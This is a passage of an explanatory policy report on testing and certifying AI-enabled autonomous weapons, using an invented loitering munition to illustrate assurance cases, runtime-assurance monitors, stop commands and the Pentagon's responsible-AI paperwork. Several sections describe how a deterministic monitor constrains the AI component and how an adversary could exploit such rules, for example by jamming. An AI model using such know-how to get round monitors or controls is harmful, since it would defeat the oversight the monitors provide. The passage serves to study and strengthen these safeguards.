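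The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. Engineers who specify too much may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which conflict because a tool is an object. If they list the objects to avoid instead, the list will miss some. Engineers who specify too little delete every behavior that looks untestable, so the designer must guess what the arm needs to do.

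A behavior can also be right in one situation and wrong in another. If a radar stops transmitting during the munition's dive, breaking off the attack makes sense when the radar may have driven into a village, but not when it is sitting in an open field. Human pilots can work this out from context, so the people who write plans for them leave many assumptions unstated, but the designers of an autonomous weapon need those assumptions in writing.

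The guidebook still recommends measurable goals "whenever possible", while accepting that some goals will be hard to quantify. Requirements should describe what the system must do, not how, and specify which decisions the system makes for itself. Programs should also record the operating constraints they have assumed, check for contradictions and allow for failure modes that nobody has documented yet. The guidebook also recommends involving people with experience of testing autonomy, because others tend to assume that a machine should do a task the way a person does. For instance, a requirement for the munition to confirm a radar visually might copy a pilot's habit when the radar's signal is better evidence.

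Showing that the munition is safe is harder still than showing that it can find radars, because the program has to show that hazards are absent rather than provide examples of success. On a crewed aircraft, the pilot may catch a hazard that the designers missed, but nobody is aboard the munition to do that.

### How an assurance case works

An assurance case begins with a top claim about the system. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose one for all military AI: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. They work at the Pentagon's AI office, the research organization MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. They define assurance as grounds for "sufficient confidence" in this claim. The directive uses the same phrase, so one possible reading is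 that it requires an accepted assurance case.

Engineers break the top claim into sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as flight trials, simulations, training records or mathematical proofs about software. They also explain why the evidence supports each sub-claim. The National Academies raise the possibility that the purpose of testing is to produce the evidence that completes an assurance argument.

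The engineers also record their assumptions, which can link the arguments of different organizations. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a supplier arguing that a component has certain safety properties, a manufacturer arguing that the whole system is acceptably safe for its intended use, and an operating company arguing the same for its particular use. With the munition, the maker of the radar sensor might promise a certain accuracy at temperatures above freezing. The munition's manufacturer would then have to list that limit as an assumption, and a unit in the Arctic could see that the argument did not cover use there.

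The last part of the safety argument covers reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. The autonomy guidebook calls these "defeaters" and tells programs to look for them. Suppose the munition flies past civilian radars 200 times without attacking one, but all the radars are the same model. The result is weak evidence about whether it would attack other models. The program can test more models, narrow its claim to the one it tested, or leave the doubt in the document for reviewers to weigh.

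### An assurance case for the example munition

As an example with invented figures, suppose officials decide that unintended engagements are acceptably rare if they happen on no more than 1 flight in 1,000. Someone has to choose this limit, because an assurance case does not supply it, and the process Kapusta and colleagues describe sets no acceptable level of risk for any system. The engineers then list the ways an unintended engagement could happen and divide the allowance, which equals 10 per 10,000 flights, among them.

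| Sub-claim | Allowance per 10,000 flights | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition attacks only inside the area and time limits and outside keep-out circles around known civilian radars | 1 | **Tests:** flights and induced faults. **Analysis:** proof of the monitor's logic | A jammer sends false positions that the munition accepts |
| It does not attack a civilian radar that is missing from the operators' map | 5 | **Tests:** flights past civilian radars. **Simulation:** rare mixtures of signals. **Operator procedure:** a survey before launch | The enemy puts an imitation transmitter on a school after the survey |
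| Attacks on real targets cause no more collateral damage than the commander accepted | 2 | **Analysis:** blast and fragments. **Operator procedure:** a check for people near likely radar sites | A mobile radar parks beside a clinic during the flight |
| Operators load the area, targets and keep-out circles that the commander intended | 2 | **Tests:** trials with tired crews. **Operator procedure:** a second person checks the entries | The commander changes the plan after launch, when the radio link is down |

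The engineers can add the allowances even if the failures are related, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But the total covers only the routes they listed, so the case needs a further sub-claim that no other route adds much. That sub-claim rests on analysis by engineers and operators who have tried to think of other routes. A list of thresholds depends on the same assumption, which is usually left unstated.

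The second row is the hardest to support. At the strict setting described earlier, the munition mistakes 0.5% of civilian radars for enemy ones. If it passes each of 20 civilian radars in a box once, it could attack one on up to 10% of flights. That is 1,000 per 10,000 flights, and the allowance is 5. Better software alone is unlikely to close that gap, so the program adds an operator procedure. Intelligence staff map the civilian radars before launch, and operators load a keep-out circle around each one. If the survey misses 1 radar in 20, one unmapped radar remains in the box and the figure falls to 50 per 10,000.

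That is still ten times too high. Reaching 5 requires an average of no more than 0.1 unmapped civilian radars per box. With a survey of the same quality, commanders could use the munition only in boxes that average two civilian radars or fewer. The strict setting would easily have met a requirement to mistake no more than 1% of civilian radars, but that result would not have shown that the munition was unsuitable for crowded areas. The assurance case shows this restriction and that it depends on the intelligence staff as much as on the software.

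### Runtime assurance

The first row of the table depends on runtime assurance, the monitoring method mentioned earlier. The autonomy guidebook describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous component. Because the wrapper is deterministic, it always produces the same response to the same inputs, which makes it much easier to check than a machine-learning model.

The munition's AI would propose each maneuver. Several times a second, the monitor would use the estimated position, heading, speed and time remaining to calculate whether the munition could still turn away before reaching the edge of the box. If the margin became too small, the monitor would take control and ditch the munition.

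Suppose the munition flies at 50 meters per second, the monitor can take 2 seconds to respond, and a turn needs 200 meters. The munition could travel 300 meters toward the edge before it turned away. Its estimated position may also be wrong by 500 meters, so the monitor has to act when that estimate is 800 meters from the edge. This leaves a square 8.4 kilometers on a side, or about 71 square kilometers, compared with the 81 that remained when the program allowed only for position error.

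Without a monitor, the program might require that no combination of signals ever cause the AI to steer the munition out of the box, but nobody could test that because the possible combinations are endless. With a monitor, the requirement can read: "Whatever maneuver the AI commands, the monitor shall take control at least 800 meters from the edge and keep the munition inside the box." Testers can then replace the AI with a program that issues the worst commands they can think of, such as full speed toward the boundary. Because the monitor has only a few inputs, they can try closely spaced values of each and use mathematical proof to cover the values in between.

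The result should also still hold after the AI is retrained, as long as nobody changes the monitor or the way the munition flies. The guidebook recommends keeping safety-critical code separate from other code, so that changes to noncritical software need less testing. But a program could not reduce testing this way for the recognition software, because that software's mistakes can cause unintended engagements.

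*Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) reports a September 2025 flight test of a similar device, which decides by itself when to end the flight of a missile that strays during a trial. The team put the device on a crewed NASA aircraft and deliberately flew across virtual boundaries. It correctly issued its termination command after the crossings and after a simulated loss of satellite navigation. The test cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods, but it covered only the device's decisions and signals, not the destruction of a missile.

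The Air Force uses a "safety trip" system on the X-62, an experimental jet that AI software can fly. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team can fly an AI pilot, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* describes other work on the jet, which included tests of rules that stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by their users.

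A monitor also has drawbacks. The autonomy guidebook lists added complexity, extra computing and another component to verify, and it calls defining the safety boundary a significant challenge. An enemy who learned the munition's rules could also exploit them, for example by jamming navigation until every munition in the area ditched.

### Wrong targets inside the permitted area

Suppose the survey has missed a civilian radar 3 km inside the box, and the AI mistakes it for an enemy radar. The munition is within its area and time limits, so the monitor lets it dive. Runtime assurance works for limits that a simple program can check, such as position and time. It can't check a target's identity this way, because no simple program can dependably tell civilian radars from military ones, which is why the munition needs the AI.

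Simple rules can still catch some mistakes. The monitor could reject any signal outside the frequencies that the listed enemy radars use, which would protect a weather radar on another band but not one that shares a band with a target. It could also require the AI to reach the same answer when it observes the radar from two directions. This would reduce random errors, but a radar that resembles a target from one side may well resemble it from the other. For the remaining cases, the safety argument depends on the recognition software and the survey.

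### Certifying tasks and updating the evidence

Under task-based certification, officials approve a system for particular tasks as it shows it can perform them, much as a trainee pilot earns one qualification at a time. The autonomy guidebook contrasts this with judging each requirement pass or fail. The munition in the earlier example recognized 98% of radars that transmit continuously but only 40% of those that switch off as it approaches. Officials could certify it for use against the first kind in thinly populated desert, withhold certification for the second, and reconsider after an update.

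Certifying by task still involves thresholds, since the guidebook calls for clear, measurable metrics for each task. It also says that some evaluations will be subjective. Keeping units to the certified tasks is difficult too, because a commander short of weapons may be tempted to use the munition near a town. Each new task could require another senior review.

The guidebook also recommends continuous testing, in which a single team tests from the earliest design work through to operations and uses each result to plan the next test. An assurance case helps by showing which evidence a change affects. If engineers add a thirteenth radar type, they must retest recognition and check that operators can handle the longer target list, but the evidence on the area limit should still hold. Kapusta and colleagues say that assurance lasts only while the system stays within its scope, it remains effective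 and its risks remain acceptable, and that the program must reassess assurance regularly and after major changes.

It is uncertain how quickly this could happen in a war. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI updates within hours or days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He suggested that specially qualified people in combat units might do some of the testing. According to the guidebook, however, current policy does not always support continuous testing, and contracts may not provide for it.

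### What the CNAS study recommends

Shanahan was speaking at the March 2025 launch of *Safe and Effective*, Josh Wallin's study for CNAS. Wallin recommends that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new testing concerns, so that users and testers do not encounter "hidden AI". The case for the area limit assumes that conventional software estimates the munition's position. If a contractor had used a neural network for this without disclosing it, the argument could fail and reviewers would have no reason to suspect it. Wallin would select systems for extra scrutiny by the characteristics that make them hard to test, because a broad definition of AI could also cover older software that testers already understand.

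He also wants operators to work with developers from early on. At the launch, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, he described a program by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, whose AI had easily beaten a human pilot in simulated dogfights. In a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same novel maneuvers that had excited its developers in simulation. A simulation that provides good evidence that software can win dogfights may still provide poor evidence of whether pilots will let it fly. CNAS recommends that developers consider early how well operators will be able to understand a system's choices, and that the department provide shared, validated simulation tools so that programs don't each build their own. It also recommends adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, because their failures pose different risks to human life.

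The study partly supports the other camp on requirements, since it calls for testable metrics for the AI principles and for turning "equitability" into performance parameters that testers can assess. But it also recommends that program offices, testers and operators keep revising the performance metrics, because technical scores may not match performance in operations. This is a reason not to fix a recognition rate years in advance.

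### The Nimrod safety case

An organization can also write an assurance case to justify a decision it has already made. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. In its safety case for the Nimrod (an assurance case about safety), the Ministry of Defence had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

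Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the ministry had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The personnel and engineers at the Nimrods' base took no part, and very few knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, had not been properly closed off or mitigated. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

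Haddon-Cave considers this a general weakness of military safety cases. He calls them self-fulfilling prophecies because they argue that equipment is safe without examining what might make it unsafe. An earlier inquiry into British rail safety heard similar complaints that consultants wrote safety cases to satisfy regulations and auditors checked the paperwork.

The same could happen with the Pentagon's version. In the process that Kapusta and colleagues describe, a program repeats its assessments and improvements until reviewers accept the case, and the listed steps don't include abandoning the system. The munition's program could also get the result it wanted without changing the weapon. If its calculation gave 50 unintended engagements per 10,000 flights, it could assume a better survey, lower its estimate of unmapped radars from one per box to one in every ten boxes, and report 5.

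Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and he recommended that the ministry keep them. He wanted the military to write short ones itself, with a major role for frontline operators and maintainers, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody started by assuming safety. He also endorsed the advice of two University of York specialists, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, to argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe. A pass mark might not have saved XV230 either. People thought the Nimrod was safe because of its flying record, so a pass mark based on that record would probably have cleared the aircraft.

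The autonomy guidebook's advice to record defeaters addresses the same bias, but only if someone competent is looking for them. Kelly has warned that programs often have people who can build a safety case but lack people who can challenge one. Some researchers hope to automate part of the review, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using language models for it. Software may be better at checking that an argument follows the rules of its notation than at detecting that it omits a hazard, such as a hot pipe.

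Reviewers can also decide in advance what would make them reject a safety case. Kapusta and colleagues already have programs choose the types of evidence and the method of review before the main assessments begin. A program could add a rule that reviewers must reject the case if any serious hazard remains open or if a key assumption, such as the quality of the survey, lacks evidence. Under that rule, reviewers would have had to reject the Nimrod's safety case because it left serious hazards open.

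## The case for meeting the principles through documents and review

In an assurance case, a program makes a claim about a weapon, and reviewers can reject it. The officials who ran the Pentagon's responsible AI work took a looser approach, in which a program meets the five AI principles mainly by answering set questions, recording the answers and having people review them throughout the system's life.

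Documents and review suit the principles that mainly concern people and procedures, because a dated record is better evidence of what people did than a flight trial. The principles also cover all of the department's AI, including business software. It makes sense to ask who can switch off a munition or a payroll system, but no single threshold would suit both. Program staff can also answer questions before there is anything to test, which is when the first senior review takes place.

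### The tenets and the Pathway

*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the principles "not quite sufficient" as a guide to implementation. The Department of Defense (2021) tried to fill the gap with a memorandum that Kathleen Hicks issued 15 months after the department adopted the principles. The memorandum sets out six tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI "ecosystem" (cooperation with industry, universities and allies), and the AI workforce.

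Requirements validation is the tenet closest to the testers' problem. It commits the department to building responsible AI into "all applicable AI requirements", including those approved by the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a board of senior officers. Taken literally, this would put the principles in the same documents as a munition's range and speed, where a program could fail them. But the memorandum does not describe what such a requirement would look like, and the word "applicable" lets a program argue that its requirements don't qualify. The tenet on warfighter trust is also partly technical, since it calls for a testing framework that combines real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback.

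Hicks gave a working group 150 days to turn the tenets into a plan with timelines and, "as applicable", metrics. The resulting Pathway came out in June 2022, about eight months late. It has 64 lines of effort, according to the *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads this work. The lines of effort follow the tenets, so requirements validation has its own, but they assign work to offices within the department and don't set specifications for weapons. A munition's program manager could learn from them who is supposed to improve the requirements process, but not what recognition rate to demand.

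The Pathway also introduced "gates" between the phases of development, where a team should address certain recommended considerations before moving on. One early step, for example, is to measure how well existing systems do the job, as a baseline for judging the AI. The directive more specifically requires the services to design weapons to use robust AI in accordance with the Pathway, so that they withstand real-world conditions, attacks on the AI and spoofing.

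### The worksheets and the Toolkit

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, began working on the principles in March 2020 and published its guidelines in November 2021. The guidelines are worksheets for planning, development and deployment that vendors and officials fill in together. The unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes a year in which 11 vendors tried them. Each worksheet took roughly 2 to 6 hours, depending heavily on how risky the project was. Several vendors at first gave answers too short for anyone to judge whether they were complying.

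One vendor was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing its algorithm. The unit promised confidentiality and explained that it needed only a description of the vendor's metrics, not the source code. That resolved the issue, which suggests that a program can get useful records from a contractor without first resolving a dispute over intellectual property.

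CDAO based its Responsible AI Toolkit on these worksheets and on civilian standards, and announced it in November 2023 (CDAO, *Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023). The Toolkit is a web application that takes a team through questions at each stage of a project, from setting foundations to monitoring a fielded system. Users can filter the questions by job or by ethical principle and export their answers. It also lists more than 70 tools, most of them open-source, for tasks such as checking data for bias.

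The Toolkit's basic record is the "statement of concern", a sentence or two about a risk or an opportunity. The team estimates its impact and likelihood, proposes mitigations and starts planning how to assess them. For the example munition, one statement might be, "The munition may attack a civilian radar that the survey missed." The team would rate the impact as severe and list better surveys as a mitigation. It could assess this mitigation by having intelligence staff survey ten practice areas where testers already know the position of every radar.

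CDAO asks whether every requirement, concern and mitigation has a means of assessment and "benchmarks of success and failure". It also expects teams to translate operational requirements into functional ones and then into technical specifications. A team that did all this properly would write numerical thresholds much like those in the earlier table. But the Toolkit does not supply them, and because it is a self-assessment, a team that answers "no" does not automatically fail.

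The Toolkit's developers wanted it to be useful in the senior reviews. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) lists among the Toolkit's priorities a process for demonstrating that a weapon is consistent with the principles, as both reviews require. Johnson was then the department's acting chief of responsible AI. The team planned a version specific to the directive and "mock reviews" to refine the paperwork. It also hoped to use the directive as a trial before other policies adopted the same consistency requirement.

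### What is still in use in 2026

CDAO still offers the Toolkit, now under the Department of War name, as a "self-evaluation resource" and still calls it a minimum viable product (a first working version). It is unclear whether the version for the directive's reviews was ever finished. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a self-assessment guide for defense organizations, refers them to both the Toolkit and the separate Responsible AI Pathway. The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets are still used, at least as source material for the Toolkit, but it is unclear whether the unit still has vendors complete them. The tenets affect weapons mainly through the Responsible AI Pathway, which programs must follow only as long as the 2023 directive or a successor requires it.

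*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth as a complete shift in the department's priorities "from principles to timelines". Hegseth judged moving too slowly to be riskier than "imperfect alignment", and he ordered a monthly board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. Neither the principles nor the Pathway is a statute, so the board could presumably waive paperwork based on them.

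Congress has pushed the other way. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures and principles for ethical use. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would go further by requiring AI in these weapons to be consistent with the principles and the Pathway as they stood on January 1, 2025. The department would also have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

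### Dividing up three principles

The reliable, traceable and governable principles each contain something testers can measure. They also contain parts that a program can only document, and others that somebody has to judge.

| Principle | What testers can measure | What a program can only document | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performance in each defined use, and whether planners agree on what the use covers | The approved uses, software versions and test history | Whether the uses are narrow enough, and whether a changed battlefield still fits them |
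| Traceable | How often auditors can reconstruct a decision, and how well people do on tests of understanding | Where the training data came from, who labeled it and why developers chose it | How much understanding each job needs |
| Governable | How quickly and how often a stop works | Who may order a stop, and who decides when to return to older software | Which consequences matter, and how long the weapon may fly without control |

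### Reliable

The "reliable" principle requires "explicit, well-defined uses". "Destroying mobile air-defense radars" is too vague a definition, because it would cover sending the munition over a city in a storm. A better one would be "attacking the twelve listed radar types in winds up to 15 meters per second, in areas where the survey found no more than two civilian radars".

CDAO asks teams whether they have identified the limits of responsible use in terms that users easily understand. A program could test this by giving ten mission planners the same 30 proposed missions and asking which ones fall within the approved use. If the planners split six to four over a mission near a harbor, the definition of approved use needs a sentence about ships' radars.

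Once the program has defined a use, it can measure performance within it. But no trial can show whether officials chose the right uses, and someone has to notice when conditions no longer match them. For example, an enemy might fit a listed radar with a new transmitter without changing the radar's name. Intelligence staff would still report a listed type, but the munition would receive a signal it had never been tested against.

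The principle also requires testing across a system's entire life cycle. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* calls for continuous testing and monitoring during use, with checks that the task definition and the incoming data remain valid. This is easier for a logistics program, which produces results every day, than for a munition that may sit in a crate for five years and then fly once. The munition's program could instead run recent recordings of enemy radars through the fielded software. A sample requirement for the reliable principle could read:

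"Every 90 days, the program shall run the fielded software on 200 new recordings of each listed radar type. If the software recognizes fewer than 180 recordings of any type, the program shall notify every unit within 24 hours and remove that type from the approved uses until the software passes a retest."

If the software's true recognition rate for a type is 95%, this check will raise a false alarm about once in a thousand times. If the rate has dropped to 85%, the check will detect the problem about 97% of the time. But twelve types would need 2,400 new recordings every three months, and in peacetime an enemy may not switch its radars on often enough to provide them. The program could test less often or accept fewer recordings, but it would then take longer to notice a decline.

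Monitoring also takes money. The Defense Innovation Unit found in 2022 that military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring a model after deployment and in many cases depended on vendors to monitor themselves. A program can therefore have a thorough monitoring plan on file and do little monitoring. The requirement for the munition would at least expose this, because it would be clear after 90 days whether the results exist.

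### Traceable

Traceability includes knowing what went into the software. CDAO's questions cover how developers collected and labeled their data, who had access to it, how they recorded changes and whether the data is out of date. Programs can put the answers on a data card, which describes a dataset, and use a similar model card for the trained software. According to Courtney, however, no binding standard sets the structure of data cards or the labeling conventions, so one service may be unable to use another's data to retrain or check a model.

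A program can test whether its data cards work, even though they are only documents. Suppose the developers discover that someone mislabeled 300 recordings of an airport radar as military. Testers could time how long the program takes to list every software version trained on those recordings and every unit that has one of those versions. Food companies hold similar drills for product recalls. A program with good records might finish within a day, while one whose data cards are spread across six contractors' filing systems might take a month.

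Auditors also need to reconstruct individual decisions. For this they would need the received signal, the software's score, the munition's estimated position, the software version and the map of civilian radars that the operators loaded. They could then rerun the decision on a ground computer and check that it comes out the same. Most of this information would be in the munition's memory and would be lost when it hits its target, so the munition has to transmit the record first. If jamming blocks the transmission, the department has to decide whether the attack may go ahead unrecorded. The U.S. Senate bill would require records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions detailed enough for a review after the engagement.

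A sample requirement for the traceable principle could read: "In 40 test attacks, including 10 in which testers planted a fault, auditors from outside the program shall reproduce the munition's decision in at least 38 and identify the planted fault in at least 8 of the 10. They may use only the program's files and what the munition transmitted before impact."

The planted faults, such as an outdated map or a damaged antenna, make this a test of the records as well as the software's consistency. The auditors also need practice. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit said that defense personnel needed training in auditing AI, and that it knew of no such audit of a deployed system.

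Auditors can reproduce a decision without being able to explain it. They might confirm that the software scored a weather radar at 0.94, above the attack setting, without learning what about the signal raised the score. They could alter the recording piece by piece and watch the score change, but with a complex model the results may not give them an explanation a person can use. CDAO's *examples of statements of concern* accept that some decisions may have no human-understandable explanation, and recommend documenting the system's development and functioning even then. The Department of Defense directive is harder to satisfy because it requires technologies in these weapons to be "explainable by relevant personnel".

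The principle also requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. CDAO asks how a team will measure users' understanding but does not set a passing score. Testers can set tasks that fit each job. Operators could predict what the munition will do in described situations, as in the exercise suggested earlier. Maintainers could inspect ten munitions and find the two with outdated software, and military lawyers could pick from a list the civilian radars that the munition is most likely to confuse with targets.

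These tests work better than a written exam on neural networks, because someone can pass the exam and still be surprised by what the munition does. The results also go out of date, because a unit that passed in January may have a mostly new crew by December. The program would therefore have to record who passed and when, and test the replacements. How much a person in each job needs to understand remains a matter of judgment. A maintainer probably doesn't need to know how the recognition model works, but it is less clear how much a commander should know before approving an attack.

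### Governable

Timing a stop command looks easy, but a useful measurement has to include the operator as well as the machine.

Suppose the munition mistakes a civilian radar for a target and starts a 40-second dive, from which it cannot pull out in the last 5 seconds. The operator has 35 seconds to stop it. If noticing the mistake takes 10 seconds, entering the command 5, transmission 1 and pulling out 2, the munition breaks off after 18 seconds. An operator watching several munitions might need 30 seconds to notice, making the total 38 seconds, which is too late. The software and the radio performed equally well in both cases. A requirement that covered only the timing of those two parts would not account for the difference, and neither would one that didn't specify how many munitions each operator supervises.

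The munition rarely makes this mistake by itself, so testers would have to stage it by commanding a dive on a marked civilian object without warning the operator. They would have to use a simulator or a munition with no warhead.

Lost communications cause a bigger problem. If the stop command works 99% of the time over a clear link, but jamming blocks the link a third of the time, it works only 66% of the time overall. The program could satisfy a loose reading of the principle by showing that the munition has a stop function, even if jamming prevents the operator from using it. On a stricter reading, the operator must be able to rely on the munition stopping when needed, so it must stop by itself after losing contact. The program could set a timer so that the munition ditches after 60 seconds without a valid signal. The timer would also limit how long the munition could fly without sending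 the records auditors need.

As with the area monitor, an enemy could exploit the timer, in this case by jamming the link for a minute. Without the timer, however, an operator who had noticed a mistake might have to watch the munition search for the rest of its 30 minutes. Choosing between these risks is a policy decision that no test can settle. The U.S. Senate bill would largely settle it by law, forbidding weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves when communications are lost or degraded. This would restore the 2012 directive's safeguard for semi-autonomous weapons and extend it to autonomous ones, so the example munition could attack only while its link was working properly.

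A sample requirement for the governable principle, using the 60-second timer, could read: "When the link is working, trained operators who each supervise two munitions shall stop a dive on a marked civilian object in at least 95% of trials. When the link is cut, the munition shall abandon its mission and ditch within 60 seconds of the last valid signal in at least 99% of trials, unless it is within 5 seconds of impact."

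The program would need another requirement for false commands, since an enemy who could imitate the operator's signal could stop the munition or keep resetting its timer. It also has to document who is in charge, because a stop command is of little use if each headquarters expects another to order it. CDAO's *responsibility flows questionnaire* includes questions about who decides to deactivate a system and who decides to roll it back to an earlier version.

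The principle's other half, the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", is hard to test because testers can stage only the consequences they have thought of. They might give the munition a false position, place a decoy in its path or feed it signals unlike anything in its training data, and then check whether it detects the problem. CDAO suggests red-teaming, in which a separate team looks for ways to make a system fail, or offering bounties for vulnerabilities. If a red team devised 30 surprises and the munition detected 24 of them, the program could report a detection rate of 80%. But that rate would cover only the surprises the team devised, and the enemy may devise others.

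The munition also cannot detect some consequences of its attacks. For example, an enemy air-defense radar might also help guide civilian airliners. If the munition attacks that radar as intended, within its area and time limits, an airliner 100 km away could lose its guidance, and the munition has no sensor that would register this. A program can still turn part of the clause into a testable requirement by listing specific events the munition must detect, such as a sudden jump in estimated position. The people who choose the targets would be responsible for preventing the loss of the airliner's guidance.

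### Responsible and equitable

The responsible principle is harder to turn into a testable requirement because it applies to the department's personnel. A program can document who is responsible for each task, and CDAO's Toolkit assigns roles for this purpose, separating the person who does the work from the person accountable for it. Testers can show that an operator had 35 seconds and a clear display, but they have no agreed measure of whether the operator exercised "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in that time.

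The equitable principle is difficult to apply because it is unclear what "unintended bias" means for a weapon. A weapon is meant to treat some objects differently from others, so only the differences that nobody intended are a problem. For the munition, the clearest example is a higher error rate for one kind of civilian radar than for others.

Suppose that 90% of civilian radars come from manufacturers whose products the munition mistakes for targets 0.2% of the time. The other 10% come from a manufacturer that was rare in the training data, and the munition mistakes those 3.2% of the time. The average is 0.5%, the same as at the strict setting in the earlier example. But suppose all 20 civilian radars in a region come from the rare manufacturer. A munition that passed each one once would make an average of 0.64 mistaken identifications per flight, instead of the 0.1 that the overall average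 suggests, so people living near those radars would face more than six times the expected risk.

CDAO asks teams to choose a suitable definition of fairness and to consider how errors affect different sub-populations. Requiring equal error rates across radar manufacturers would be a poor definition here, because a program could meet it by making the munition worse at recognizing the radars it identifies best. Limiting the error rate to 1% for each manufacturer's radars would make more sense. Someone still has to choose which groups to compare, since a munition could perform equally well across manufacturers but make more mistakes with old radars than new ones, or in cities than in the countryside. Operators can also introduce bias by trusting the software's choice of target too readily.

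### How Britain turned its principles into rules

The UK Ministry of Defence also relies on documents and review, but it has made named officers responsible for them. It adopted five ethical principles in 2022 and followed them in 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), a set of internal directives on dependable AI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that JSP 936 requires each defense organization to provide statements of AI ethical assurance supported by auditable evidence. Each organization has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, who submits such a statement every year. These officers make sure that suitable processes exist, but they do not test or certify systems, and development teams adapt the rules to their own uses. The British statements are mandatory, whereas an American program can decline to use the Toolkit. However, the annual statements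 cover whole organizations rather than individual weapons, which the American senior reviews do examine. The ministry describes its implementation as being at a "formative stage", with gaps still to close in skills, data management and governance.

### Effort and performance

A team can fill in every worksheet and still build a bad munition. Critics of the documentary approach could cite the Defense Innovation Unit itself, which considers a team successful if it has at least identified and documented issues, even if it has not resolved them. The statement of concern about unmapped civilian radars could therefore stay open from the first planning meeting until the munition reached its units, even with all the paperwork in order. A team that assesses itself and wants approval also has a reason to describe its mitigations generously.

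The unit replies that vendors should be able to disclose weaknesses without fear of legal or contractual penalties. This argument has merit because the contractor may know that the munition confuses one manufacturer's radars with targets, while the government's testers might never test it against those radars. If the contractor could lose its contract by answering honestly, it would have good reason to keep quiet, and the testers would lose their best chance of finding the fault. On this view, the worksheet is meant to help testers decide where to look, and the pass or fail decision comes later.

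The unit also observed that companies that understood responsible AI well tended to perform better overall. This is weak evidence that the paperwork helps, since only 11 vendors took part and a well-run company would probably do well at both.

A record of effort comes close to satisfying the equitable principle, because the department promised only to take deliberate steps. The other principles require more, and reviewers can get some of it by having programs' answers tested. For instance, CDAO asks whether a system appropriately logs and flags its failures. If the munition's program has answered yes, reviewers could have testers cause 20 failures on a laboratory bench and count the log entries. If they found only 13, they would have reason to check the program's other answers.

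## The case that the central terms cannot be tested

Critics argue that no test can establish whether a weapon meets the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Suppose the example munition's program brings 40 requirements to the review before fielding. The munition has met the 39 that have thresholds. The last requires it to allow appropriate human judgment, and the only evidence is a paragraph explaining that a commander approves each launch. Reviewers see 40 passes, although the munition could not have failed the last requirement. In the critics' view, the other 39 results do some harm because they make the whole list look rigorous when its most important requirement has no content.

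The central objection, made by Human Rights Watch in its 2023 review of the directive, is that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 text makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it. Testers need to know at least one of these, so that they can either compare the munition with a defined level or ask whoever decides to set one. If they know neither, the program office will probably set the level itself.

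The review also criticizes the department for deleting the word "control". The 2012 directive required weapons to be robust against failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 version drops that phrase. A Pentagon official told campaigners that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. The physical act is much easier to test, because testers can check whether an operator who has decided to stop a dive is able to do so. But the deletion affects testing less than it might seem to, because the directive still requires cybersecurity, protection against tampering and a way to deactivate the weapon.

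Human Rights Watch also objects to a change in the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, which affects how testers score a strike. The definition used to cover force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend as targets, and it now covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that this leaves out harm to civilians from damage to objects nobody aimed at. If a munition hits the right radar but the blast cuts the power to a clinic, a tester could score the strike as a success. The fear is probably overstated, because the definition still includes excessive collateral damage.

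The term "autonomous" is also hard to test. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), an academic paper on how soldiers work with robots, reports that no accepted standard or benchmark can objectively establish whether a weapon is fully autonomous. This matters less for the human judgment clause, because that clause also applies to semi-autonomous weapons.

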